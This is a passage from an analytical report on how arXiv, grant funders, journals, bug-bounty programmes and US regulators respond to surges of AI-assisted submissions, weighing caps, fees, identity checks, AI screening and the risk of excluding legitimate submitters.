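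One month of data is too little to choose between these estimates. arXiv announced the limit on the day it took effect, so authors could not rush papers in beforehand, but they could hold some back for November. The number of different submitters in September and October would be more informative. If it jumped from one month to the next while the average per submitter fell, new people arrived or co-authors began taking turns submitting.

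Waiting times are a better test of fairness than the total number of submissions. If the most prolific authors now take up less of the moderators' time, other people's papers should wait less, even in a month with record submissions. arXiv could show whether they do by publishing waiting times.

### When one person can appear as many

Counting submissions per person works only if the institution can tell when two submissions come from the same person. Someone who wants to exceed a cap can open a second account, ask a colleague to submit, or use a made-up name. Bans on curl's bug reporters failed for the same reason.

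Counting submissions per person works least well on public dockets, where a campaign can file one comment under each of 100,000 names without any name having an unusual count. The student behind 7.7 million net neutrality comments used made-up names, so a cap of one comment per name would have stopped almost none of them.

Grant funders have the strongest protection against invented people, because applications come through a university or other employer that vouches for the investigator. They are more exposed to real people who swap roles. A scientist who has reached NIH's limit of six applications can write a seventh and list a colleague as its leader. UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises staff near the limit to consider carefully whom they list as principal investigator on each proposal. This is sensible planning, and the colleague may really lead the work, but outsiders can't tell it from evasion.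 NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that even supporters of a separate proposal, to limit how many grants one person can hold, worried that people would reassign the role of principal investigator.

arXiv's rule has a similar gap because it counts only the person who submits a paper, not its other authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. A team of five can send ten papers a month this way.

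Counting each paper in full against every author would stop five coauthors from getting around a per-person limit by taking turns as submitter. If they wrote ten papers together, each would have a count of ten. But physicists in the largest collaborations share authorship with thousands of colleagues on many papers a year, so this rule would block them even though they aren't flooding anyone. Dividing each paper among its authors would spare the physicists, but the five would each have a count of two, the same as if they took turns. Teams could also lower their counts by adding authors who did nothing. A workable compromise might be to count a paper in full against every author if it has fewer than, say, ten authors, and only against the submitter otherwise.

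Requiring endorsements makes extra identities harder to obtain because an established author has to vouch for each one. Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to be endorsed by an established author in their field. Previously, a university email address was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

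arXiv's stricter endorsement rule doesn't restrain people who already have accounts, and endorsers can be careless or sell their endorsements. In an older Scientific American article, Sigurdsson, an arXiv scientist, defended an earlier version of the system as "better than nothing". Submissions kept growing after the stricter rule began, and first passed 30,000 a month two months later.

Requiring a real researcher to endorse new authors makes bans more effective, because a banned author can't simply start again under an invented name. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated material they have not checked, such as a paper that still contains a chatbot's offer to make changes. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first.

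Journals have a harder task, because many accept manuscripts and letters from anyone with an email address. Researcher identifiers, such as those issued by the free registry ORCID, help separate people who share a name, but anyone can register, so a new identifier is weak evidence of a separate person. An identifier linked to an employer's records or to several years of publications is better evidence. Editors could ask for that only from newcomers who send many submissions in a short time.

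### Who loses under a cap

Not all prolific authors are producing slop, and some who post to arXiv told Times Higher Education that they could explain their output. Avasthi (2026), a researcher who opposes the limit, argues that AI tools and laboratory automation can now take a scientist from a question to a result in days, and that arXiv has tied the pace at which science enters the record to its volunteers' available hours. That description is fair, since arXiv says the limit exists to share out moderators' time. But removing the limit would not create more moderators, and papers would queue instead.

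A cap per submitter also favors teams over individuals. Under a cap of two papers a month, five co-authors who take turns submitting can submit ten, while a mathematician who works alone can submit only two. Inexperienced authors are more likely to have both papers rejected and must then wait until the next month. Requiring endorsement makes submitting harder still for people who know nobody in their field, such as independent researchers and students at small universities.

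At NIH, a limit on applications per person hurts investigators who need many attempts. If each application has a 10% chance of success, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of winning at least one grant, compared with 47% for someone who submits six. A scientist whose salary depends on grants may have good reason to submit ten, and may have written all of them without AI.

The ERC's abandoned plan for longer waits would have been hardest on people near the end of their eligibility. Under its new rules, scientists can apply for a Starting Grant until ten years after their doctorate. Someone who gets a B nine years after the doctorate already has to skip the following year, and so loses the last chance at that grant. The longer waits would have done the same to people who got a B in their eighth year.

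## How institutions responded and what keeps them able to decide

A cap on submissions per person saves reviewers' time but turns away some people with good work. Most other responses to a flood involve a similar trade-off. An institution is resilient if, as submissions rise, its decisions stay about as good and it stays about as easy to reach. A magazine that accepts stories only from authors it knows may still choose well, but it shuts out everyone else. If a regulator accepts every comment and reads none, it is easy to reach, but the comments can't inform its decisions.

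| Institution | What senders wanted | Signal that exposed the flood | Main response | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (FCC, 2017) | The appearance of public support | Shared templates, bursts, and denials by the people named | Six companies that supplied names paid settlements to New York | The settlements came years after the FCC had repealed the rules |
| Journal publisher (Frontiers) | Publications | Many papers with the same study design | Authors must confirm results with independent data | One journal rejected 739 papers, but some weak papers may have gone elsewhere |
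| Bug bounty (curl) | Bounty money | The valid share fell from over 15% to under 5% | curl stopped paying for reports | The valid share recovered, probably because AI tools improved, and reports multiplied |
| Employers (Freelancer.com) | Paid work | Tailored letters stopped predicting good work | Employers relied more on reputation | Pay and the share of jobs filled held steady, but nobody measured whether employers hired less able workers |
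| Grant funder (NIH) | Funding | Some investigators sent over 40 applications in one round | A cap of six applications a year | The first round under the cap set a record of 33,640 applications |

Most of these results are totals, which don't show whether the institution decided well. curl comes closest to an exception, because anyone can check that it was right to confirm each flaw. In the other cases, a falling total could mean that the institution had solved its problem or that good submitters had given up.

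### Raising the cost of submitting

Schmitz and colleagues recorded how governments reacted to the 84 surges in their dataset. Officials added friction in 14 cases, introduced AI tools in 21 and made small changes to a service's design in 13. Most responses were narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI.

Friction is the quickest of these responses to introduce. When comments on Japan's energy plan surged, the authorities blocked submissions from certain network addresses. The Netherlands changed its rules so intermediaries could no longer collect fees for some kinds of objection to official property valuations.

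Schmitz and colleagues write that such responses appear to work, but they did not measure the effects. One of their examples is Australia's reintroduction of fees for freedom-of-information requests, though elsewhere in the paper they say the government had only considered this. Their stronger argument is that friction has contained earlier surges that followed new technology.

A refundable deposit shows how friction could replace the lost effort of writing. In the earlier example of a $500 bug bounty, a chatbot cut the break-even chance of winning from 8% to about one in 750. Suppose the programme takes a deposit of *D* dollars and returns it if the report is valid. If writing the report costs 67 cents, sending it pays when the chance of winning exceeds

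(*D* + 0.67) / (500 + *D*)

A deposit of $43 brings the threshold back to 8%. Reporters who are usually right would lose little on average, while someone sending a thousand unchecked reports would have to put up $43,000. But a student who can't spare $43 would be shut out, however good their report was. The programme would also have to handle payments from many countries, which is partly why Stenberg rejected a fee for curl.

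A fee would work much less well for a regulator. The industry campaign in the net neutrality docket spent about 50 cents on each of its 8.5 million fake comments. A fee of $1 per comment would have tripled its costs to about $12.7 million, which an industry could still afford if it wanted the rule badly enough. An individual gets no reward for commenting and may not think it worth the trouble of paying.

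Friction, such as a fee or a CAPTCHA, does little to limit the length of submissions, since someone who pays a fee can still send 4,000 pages. Some kinds of friction stop working as AI improves, and Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably distinguish people from programs. In many countries it is illegal to charge people to apply for welfare.

### Lowering the reward

Institutions can reduce the reward for a successful submission instead of making it harder or more expensive to submit. curl did this when it stopped paying bounties. Governments can reduce a benefit, narrow eligibility or fine people for unsuccessful applications. Better AI does not weaken these measures, because they don't depend on telling people from machines. However, they usually need legislation and also hurt people with valid claims.

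Some governments may have to cut benefits even if no claim is false. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on the share of entitled people who have claimed in the past. If chatbots help the rest to claim, the extra cost comes from paying people benefits they were already legally entitled to.

Journals and funders control only part of the reward for submitting, since universities decide how much a publication or grant counts towards a job. A regulator has more control. People who flood it with comments want their position to look popular, so it lowers their reward by not treating the number of comments as a measure of support.

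### Checking identities and redesigning forms

An identity check stops people from submitting under invented names and makes a cap per person enforceable. It would have stopped the student who sent 7.7 million comments under made-up names. It would also make it harder to use someone else's name without permission. But it can't show whether the person wrote or understood the text, and a campaign can still recruit real people to submit its text.

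More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity system, though their quality varies greatly. Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea have mandatory systems, out of the 12 countries that Schmitz and colleagues searched. Nobody seems to have tested whether these four countries have fewer floods, and Schmitz and colleagues list the question as future work.

Redesigned forms can limit the length of submissions, which caps on the number of submissions and identity checks do not. If a form asks for the applicant's income, the decision they dispute and the reason in 200 words, software can check the first two answers and staff can read the third in a minute. South Korea's courts made a smaller change by introducing a service that verifies case numbers. Like a journal's check for invented references, it tests a fact regardless of who wrote the text.

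Short text boxes suit a benefit claim better than a comment on a technical rule, where the most useful submission may be a 60-page engineering study. An agency could ask everyone for a one-paragraph summary and still accept attachments. Larger redesigns, such as linking several departments' records, can take years, so they help little once a surge has started.

### Screening with AI, and what happens when senders adapt

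Most of the AI tools in the dataset handle a single step. Officials in the United Kingdom use them to analyse sentiment in comments on local development plans, and officials in Brazil use them to detect fake medical certificates. Other institutions use AI for triage, sorting submissions so that reviewers see the most promising ones first.

Suppose an institution receives 300 submissions, of which 30 are good, and its reviewers have time to read 100. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the good ones. If a program first screens all 300 and passes 90% of the good submissions and 30% of the bad ones, 27 good and 81 bad submissions remain. The reviewers can read 100 of these 108 in the same time and will find about 25 good ones.

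If *G* submissions are good and *B* are bad, the screen passes shares *g* and *b* of them, and the reviewers can read *C*, the number of good ones they find is about

*C* × *gG* / (*gG* + *bB*)

as long as more submissions pass than the reviewers can read. The result depends heavily on *b*, the share of bad submissions that pass, and senders can raise it. They can run the same kind of program on their drafts, or ask a chatbot to rewrite a draft until it scores well.

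| Situation | Good submissions reaching reviewers | Bad submissions reaching reviewers | Good ones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 30 | 270 | 10 |
| Screen passes 30% of the bad | 27 | 81 | 25 |
| Senders adapt, and 60% of the bad pass | 27 | 162 | 14 |
| Senders adapt further, and 90% of the bad pass | 27 | 243 | 10 |
| Nobody adapts, but the pool doubles with bad submissions | 27 | 171 | 14 |
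| No screen, but a fee deters 200 bad senders and 10 good ones | 20 | 70 | 20 |

Once the screen passes bad submissions as often as good ones, it is no better than choosing at random. Growth in the number of submissions alone can have a similar effect. If the pool doubles to 600 with no more good submissions, the screen can pass no more than 14% of the bad ones for reviewers to keep finding 25 good ones.

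The last row shows why institutions keep returning to friction such as fees. In this example, the fee does worse than a new screen but better than one that senders have learned to pass. It also deters a third of the people with good submissions, and the institution's records will not include them.

Staff can detect both ways a screen can fail. If more bad submissions are getting through, a smaller share of what reviewers read will be good, in this example 14% instead of 25%. To find out whether the screen is rejecting good work, reviewers have to read some of what it rejected. They could reserve 10 of their 100 places for random picks from the rejected pile, which would cut the number of good submissions they find from 25 to about 23. Over ten rounds, these picks should include one or two good submissions if the screen still works as designed, and about six if it has started to reject 40%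 of the good ones.

The average error rate also doesn't show whose submissions the screen rejects. Wrongly rejecting 10% of good submissions might be tolerable if the errors were random, but if they fall mostly on people writing in a second language, the same people will be rejected repeatedly, so an institution needs a way for them to appeal. *Clarkesworld* effectively has one, since Clarke personally reads the stories that the automated check sets aside.

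A screen lasts longer if it tests something that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as a second dataset that confirms a paper's result. Schneier and Sanders expect that AI defences will never gain a permanent advantage, and the table suggests why. An institution that relies on screening has to keep measuring and replacing its screen.

### Closing the channel, or preparing earlier

When nothing else works in time, an institution can stop accepting submissions, as *Clarkesworld* did for some weeks in 2023. Closing takes almost no effort and keeps the flood from reaching reviewers. A partial closure can last much longer. Schneier and Sanders expect magazines that want only human writing to have to limit submissions to authors they trust. That would keep quality up for a while, but a new writer has no obvious way to become trusted if no magazine will read their first story.

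Schmitz and colleagues predict that governments will tend to fall back on friction because, once a surge has begun, nothing else is ready. They make three recommendations to avoid this:

- Governments should audit their services for exposure to floods. The most exposed are those where success is worth a lot of money and the difficulty of applying has kept numbers down, such as court claims.
- They should plan how to build digital identity into the most exposed services.
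- They should have lawyers establish now which responses the law allows, including the use of AI to process requests.

These recommendations are based on theory and past surges because the dataset contains no measured outcomes. The audit and the legal review are cheap enough to justify anyway. Digital identity is expensive and would change who can take part, so justifying it requires evidence that nobody has collected yet.

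### Why the number of comments has no legal weight

US regulators have less freedom than a magazine or employer to discard submissions. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, requires agencies to consider relevant points that commenters raise, though not to change a rule in response to each one. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" if the agency has not explained it reasonably.

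If one engineer shows that a proposed standard for water heaters cannot work in flats without an outside wall, the agency has to address that problem, or a court may reject the rule. If 50,000 people send a letter making the same point, the agency still has only one problem to address. If the letter says only that the senders oppose the rule, the agency can answer all of them in a sentence. Tax officials told GAO that their legal obligations are the same however many comments arrive.

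Personal opinions can still be relevant. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, points out that the act invites "written data, views, or arguments", and argues that people's preferences often bear on an agency's choice. An agency deciding how much noise an airport may make at night has good reason to care how residents feel about being woken. But a survey of residents would measure those feelings better than a count of comments would.

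The law also cannot stop a large volume of comments from swaying officials. The federal act does not govern the South Coast air district's rules, because the district is a regional agency, but insiders there believed that the 20,000 emails against the gas appliance rules had influenced the board's vote. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes all of those emails as AI-generated, which goes further than the evidence.

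Telling board members "We received 20,000 emails against the rules" encourages them to treat the total as public opinion. Staff could have reduced the number's influence and given the board better grounds for a decision by summarizing the distinct arguments, then reporting how many emails came through one company's platform and the result of the identity check. Sentiment tools like those in the United Kingdom also report totals, so a campaign can shift their results just by sending more submissions.

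### The Administrative Conference's advice

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) lists CAPTCHAs and software that groups duplicate comments among the tools ACUS suggested.

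ACUS also suggested that agencies welcome single comments with many signatures from mass campaigns, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. This lets honest organisers show how many members agree without filing the same letter 50,000 times. For identical comments that arrive separately, ACUS advised agencies to consider posting one example, or to report the number of copies if they have the resources. It also advised them to flag computer-generated comments.

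The advice predates ChatGPT, and its definition of a computer-generated comment is dated. ACUS meant comments that software both wrote and submitted in place of a person. A comment that a resident drafts with a chatbot and then submits falls outside that definition, as do most of the submissions that now strain agencies, since people usually still send them themselves.

ACUS is returning to the subject. Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that in April the agency sought consultants for a project on processing public comments, which is meant to lead to a formal recommendation. PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* lists a 2026 request for public comments on the same topic. ACUS does not appear to have adopted any new advice yet.

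### Comments on tax rules

GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles comments on proposed rules. Most tax rules attract few comments. Of ten proposals GAO picked at random, four drew five or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrency drew 44,821 posted comments, and one on tax credits for clean hydrogen drew 29,989.

Interest groups gave their members templates for the hydrogen comments, so duplicate-finding software could group many of them. By contrast, some people who commented on digital assets reported using AI. IRS officials told GAO that AI produces a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. Other commenters complained that AI-written "spam" would make their own concerns harder to hear.

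IRS lawyers believe staff must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. If "unique" refers to the wording, an organiser could have a model rewrite one letter 10,000 times, and staff would have to address each version. Reading them at two minutes each would take 333 hours. If it refers to the point being made, staff can answer all 10,000 together, but only after they have been identified as making the same point.

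The IRS has software for finding near-duplicate comments but had used it on only about five proposed rules. Officials said that uploading the comments and setting up accounts sometimes took longer than sorting the comments by hand. The agency had no way to identify comments written with AI and no formal written policy on mass comments.

GAO recommended that the IRS adopt such a policy. The Treasury, its parent department, disagreed, saying its guidelines were deliberately flexible and reflected long experience with mass comments. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments, and it lists the recommendation as open.

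The Treasury has some evidence for its position, since officials said that neither flood had substantially delayed the rules. But they also said they had enough staff at the time, which may not be true in the next flood. GAO's report does not show that either decision suffered. GAO argues for a policy because the agency has been coping without one, and because AI steadily increases the staff time needed for its method of reading by hand.

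### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, label comments that belong to a mass campaign, and publish a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. The bill describes mass comments as "a vital part" of rulemaking and would not change how agencies consider them.

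As introduced, H.R. 9643 let agencies post a single example of a mass comment along with the number of copies. Committee chairman James Comer then offered a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which keeps the bill's verification and labels but drops that option.

Posting only one example from a campaign, along with a total, saves staff time and makes a docket easier to read, but it prevents outsiders from checking the agency's work. Analysts and journalists could examine the net neutrality campaigns because the FCC had published every comment. Without the full set of comments, the public would have to trust the agency's count, and totals on regulations.gov have been badly wrong before.

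The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 July 2026, according to its *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The vote was 24 to 19, and Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, records that all the votes in favour came from Republicans and all those against from Democrats. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists nothing after that vote, so the full House does not appear to have acted on it.

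The bill's main requirement, a check that a person pressed the submit button, would have stopped the student's automated comments if the check worked. It would not stop a click farm, whose workers are human, or show whether the person named on a comment had agreed to it. Read strictly, the requirement could also block a charity that uses a program to upload its members' letters.

The labels would also be hard to apply. The bill defines a mass comment as part of an "organized submission" of identical or "substantively identical" comments, but similar wording doesn't prove organisation. An agency that labelled only exact copies would miss campaigns that use AI to vary their wording, while one that labelled similar comments too would include people who had only asked the same chatbot for help. The bill leaves this problem to guidance from the White House budget office, which would have 240 days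 to write it.

### Who gets shut out

Schneier and Sanders describe the contest between AI-written submissions and AI screening as an arms race. They welcome the wider access to writing help that AI provides, oppose its use for fraud, and want institutions to use AI to handle the remaining submissions without keeping people out.

Their essay relies on examples, and research on hiring only partly supports the claim about access, because chatbots improved weaker applicants' letters but did not get them more interviews. So if an institution does nothing about the volume, AI can make it easier to submit something good without making it easier to get a fair hearing.

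Schmitz and colleagues summarise the evidence on friction, which comes mostly from research on public services. Extra steps deter poorer people and people less comfortable with computers more than others. Conversely, places that let people register to vote online consistently see more of them register. These findings concern benefits and voting, but the same mechanism is likely to apply to manuscripts and bug reports. A $43 deposit or a trip to an office is much harder for some people than for others.

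Public Citizen opposes any limit on individuals' ability to comment and accepts that they may use AI to write or edit their comments. Public Citizen's Skerry still wants technology that can separate fake comments from real ones. But the group opposes agencies' use of AI anywhere in rulemaking because it fears that officials will stop engaging with what people wrote. A lawsuit by the National Student Legal Defense Network alleges that the Department of Education used AI to review and answer comments.

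These positions are hard to combine. If a docket holds 100,000 differently worded comments and nobody may use AI to group them, staff must either spend thousands of hours reading or skim. Skerry allows a fallback in which people check the software's work. That seems workable for grouping, since staff can read a sample from each group and check that the comments make the same point. It works less well for drafting replies, because a tired official may approve a fluent answer to an argument that nobody made.

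Advocates have also warned that rules against fake comments will discredit real ones. In 2021, a coalition objected in *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, published by Free Press, that ACUS's draft advice might still treat mass comments as a disruption. It argued that mass participation matters especially to communities of colour, which federal policies often harm. The statement includes no estimate of how many people such rules would deter, but the concern is reasonable, because a "mass comment" label could lead officials to discount a letter that 10,000 real nurses chose to sign.

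Identity checks also threaten anonymous speech. GAO notes that regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, which protects people such as an engineer who reports a safety failure at work. But the people whose names the industry campaign took from stolen records were also harmed, because the public docket attributed opinions to them that they had never expressed.

Institutions can reduce this conflict by requiring organisations that file thousands of comments to keep proof that each person agreed, and by telephoning a random sample of those people. Someone sending a single comment would not need to identify themselves. These rules would have exposed the false consent records in the industry campaign without burdening the engineer. An organiser could still pose as thousands of individuals, so the agency would also need to check its server logs for signs of bulk filing.

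An institution can also test whether its rules shut out people it needs by tracking the share of accepted submissions that come from newcomers. Their share of all senders is a poor guide, because a good rule may deter careless newcomers most. If first-time authors wrote 30 of every 100 papers a journal accepted before a rule and 15 of every 100 afterwards, either some good newcomers have stopped submitting or reviewers are missing more of them.
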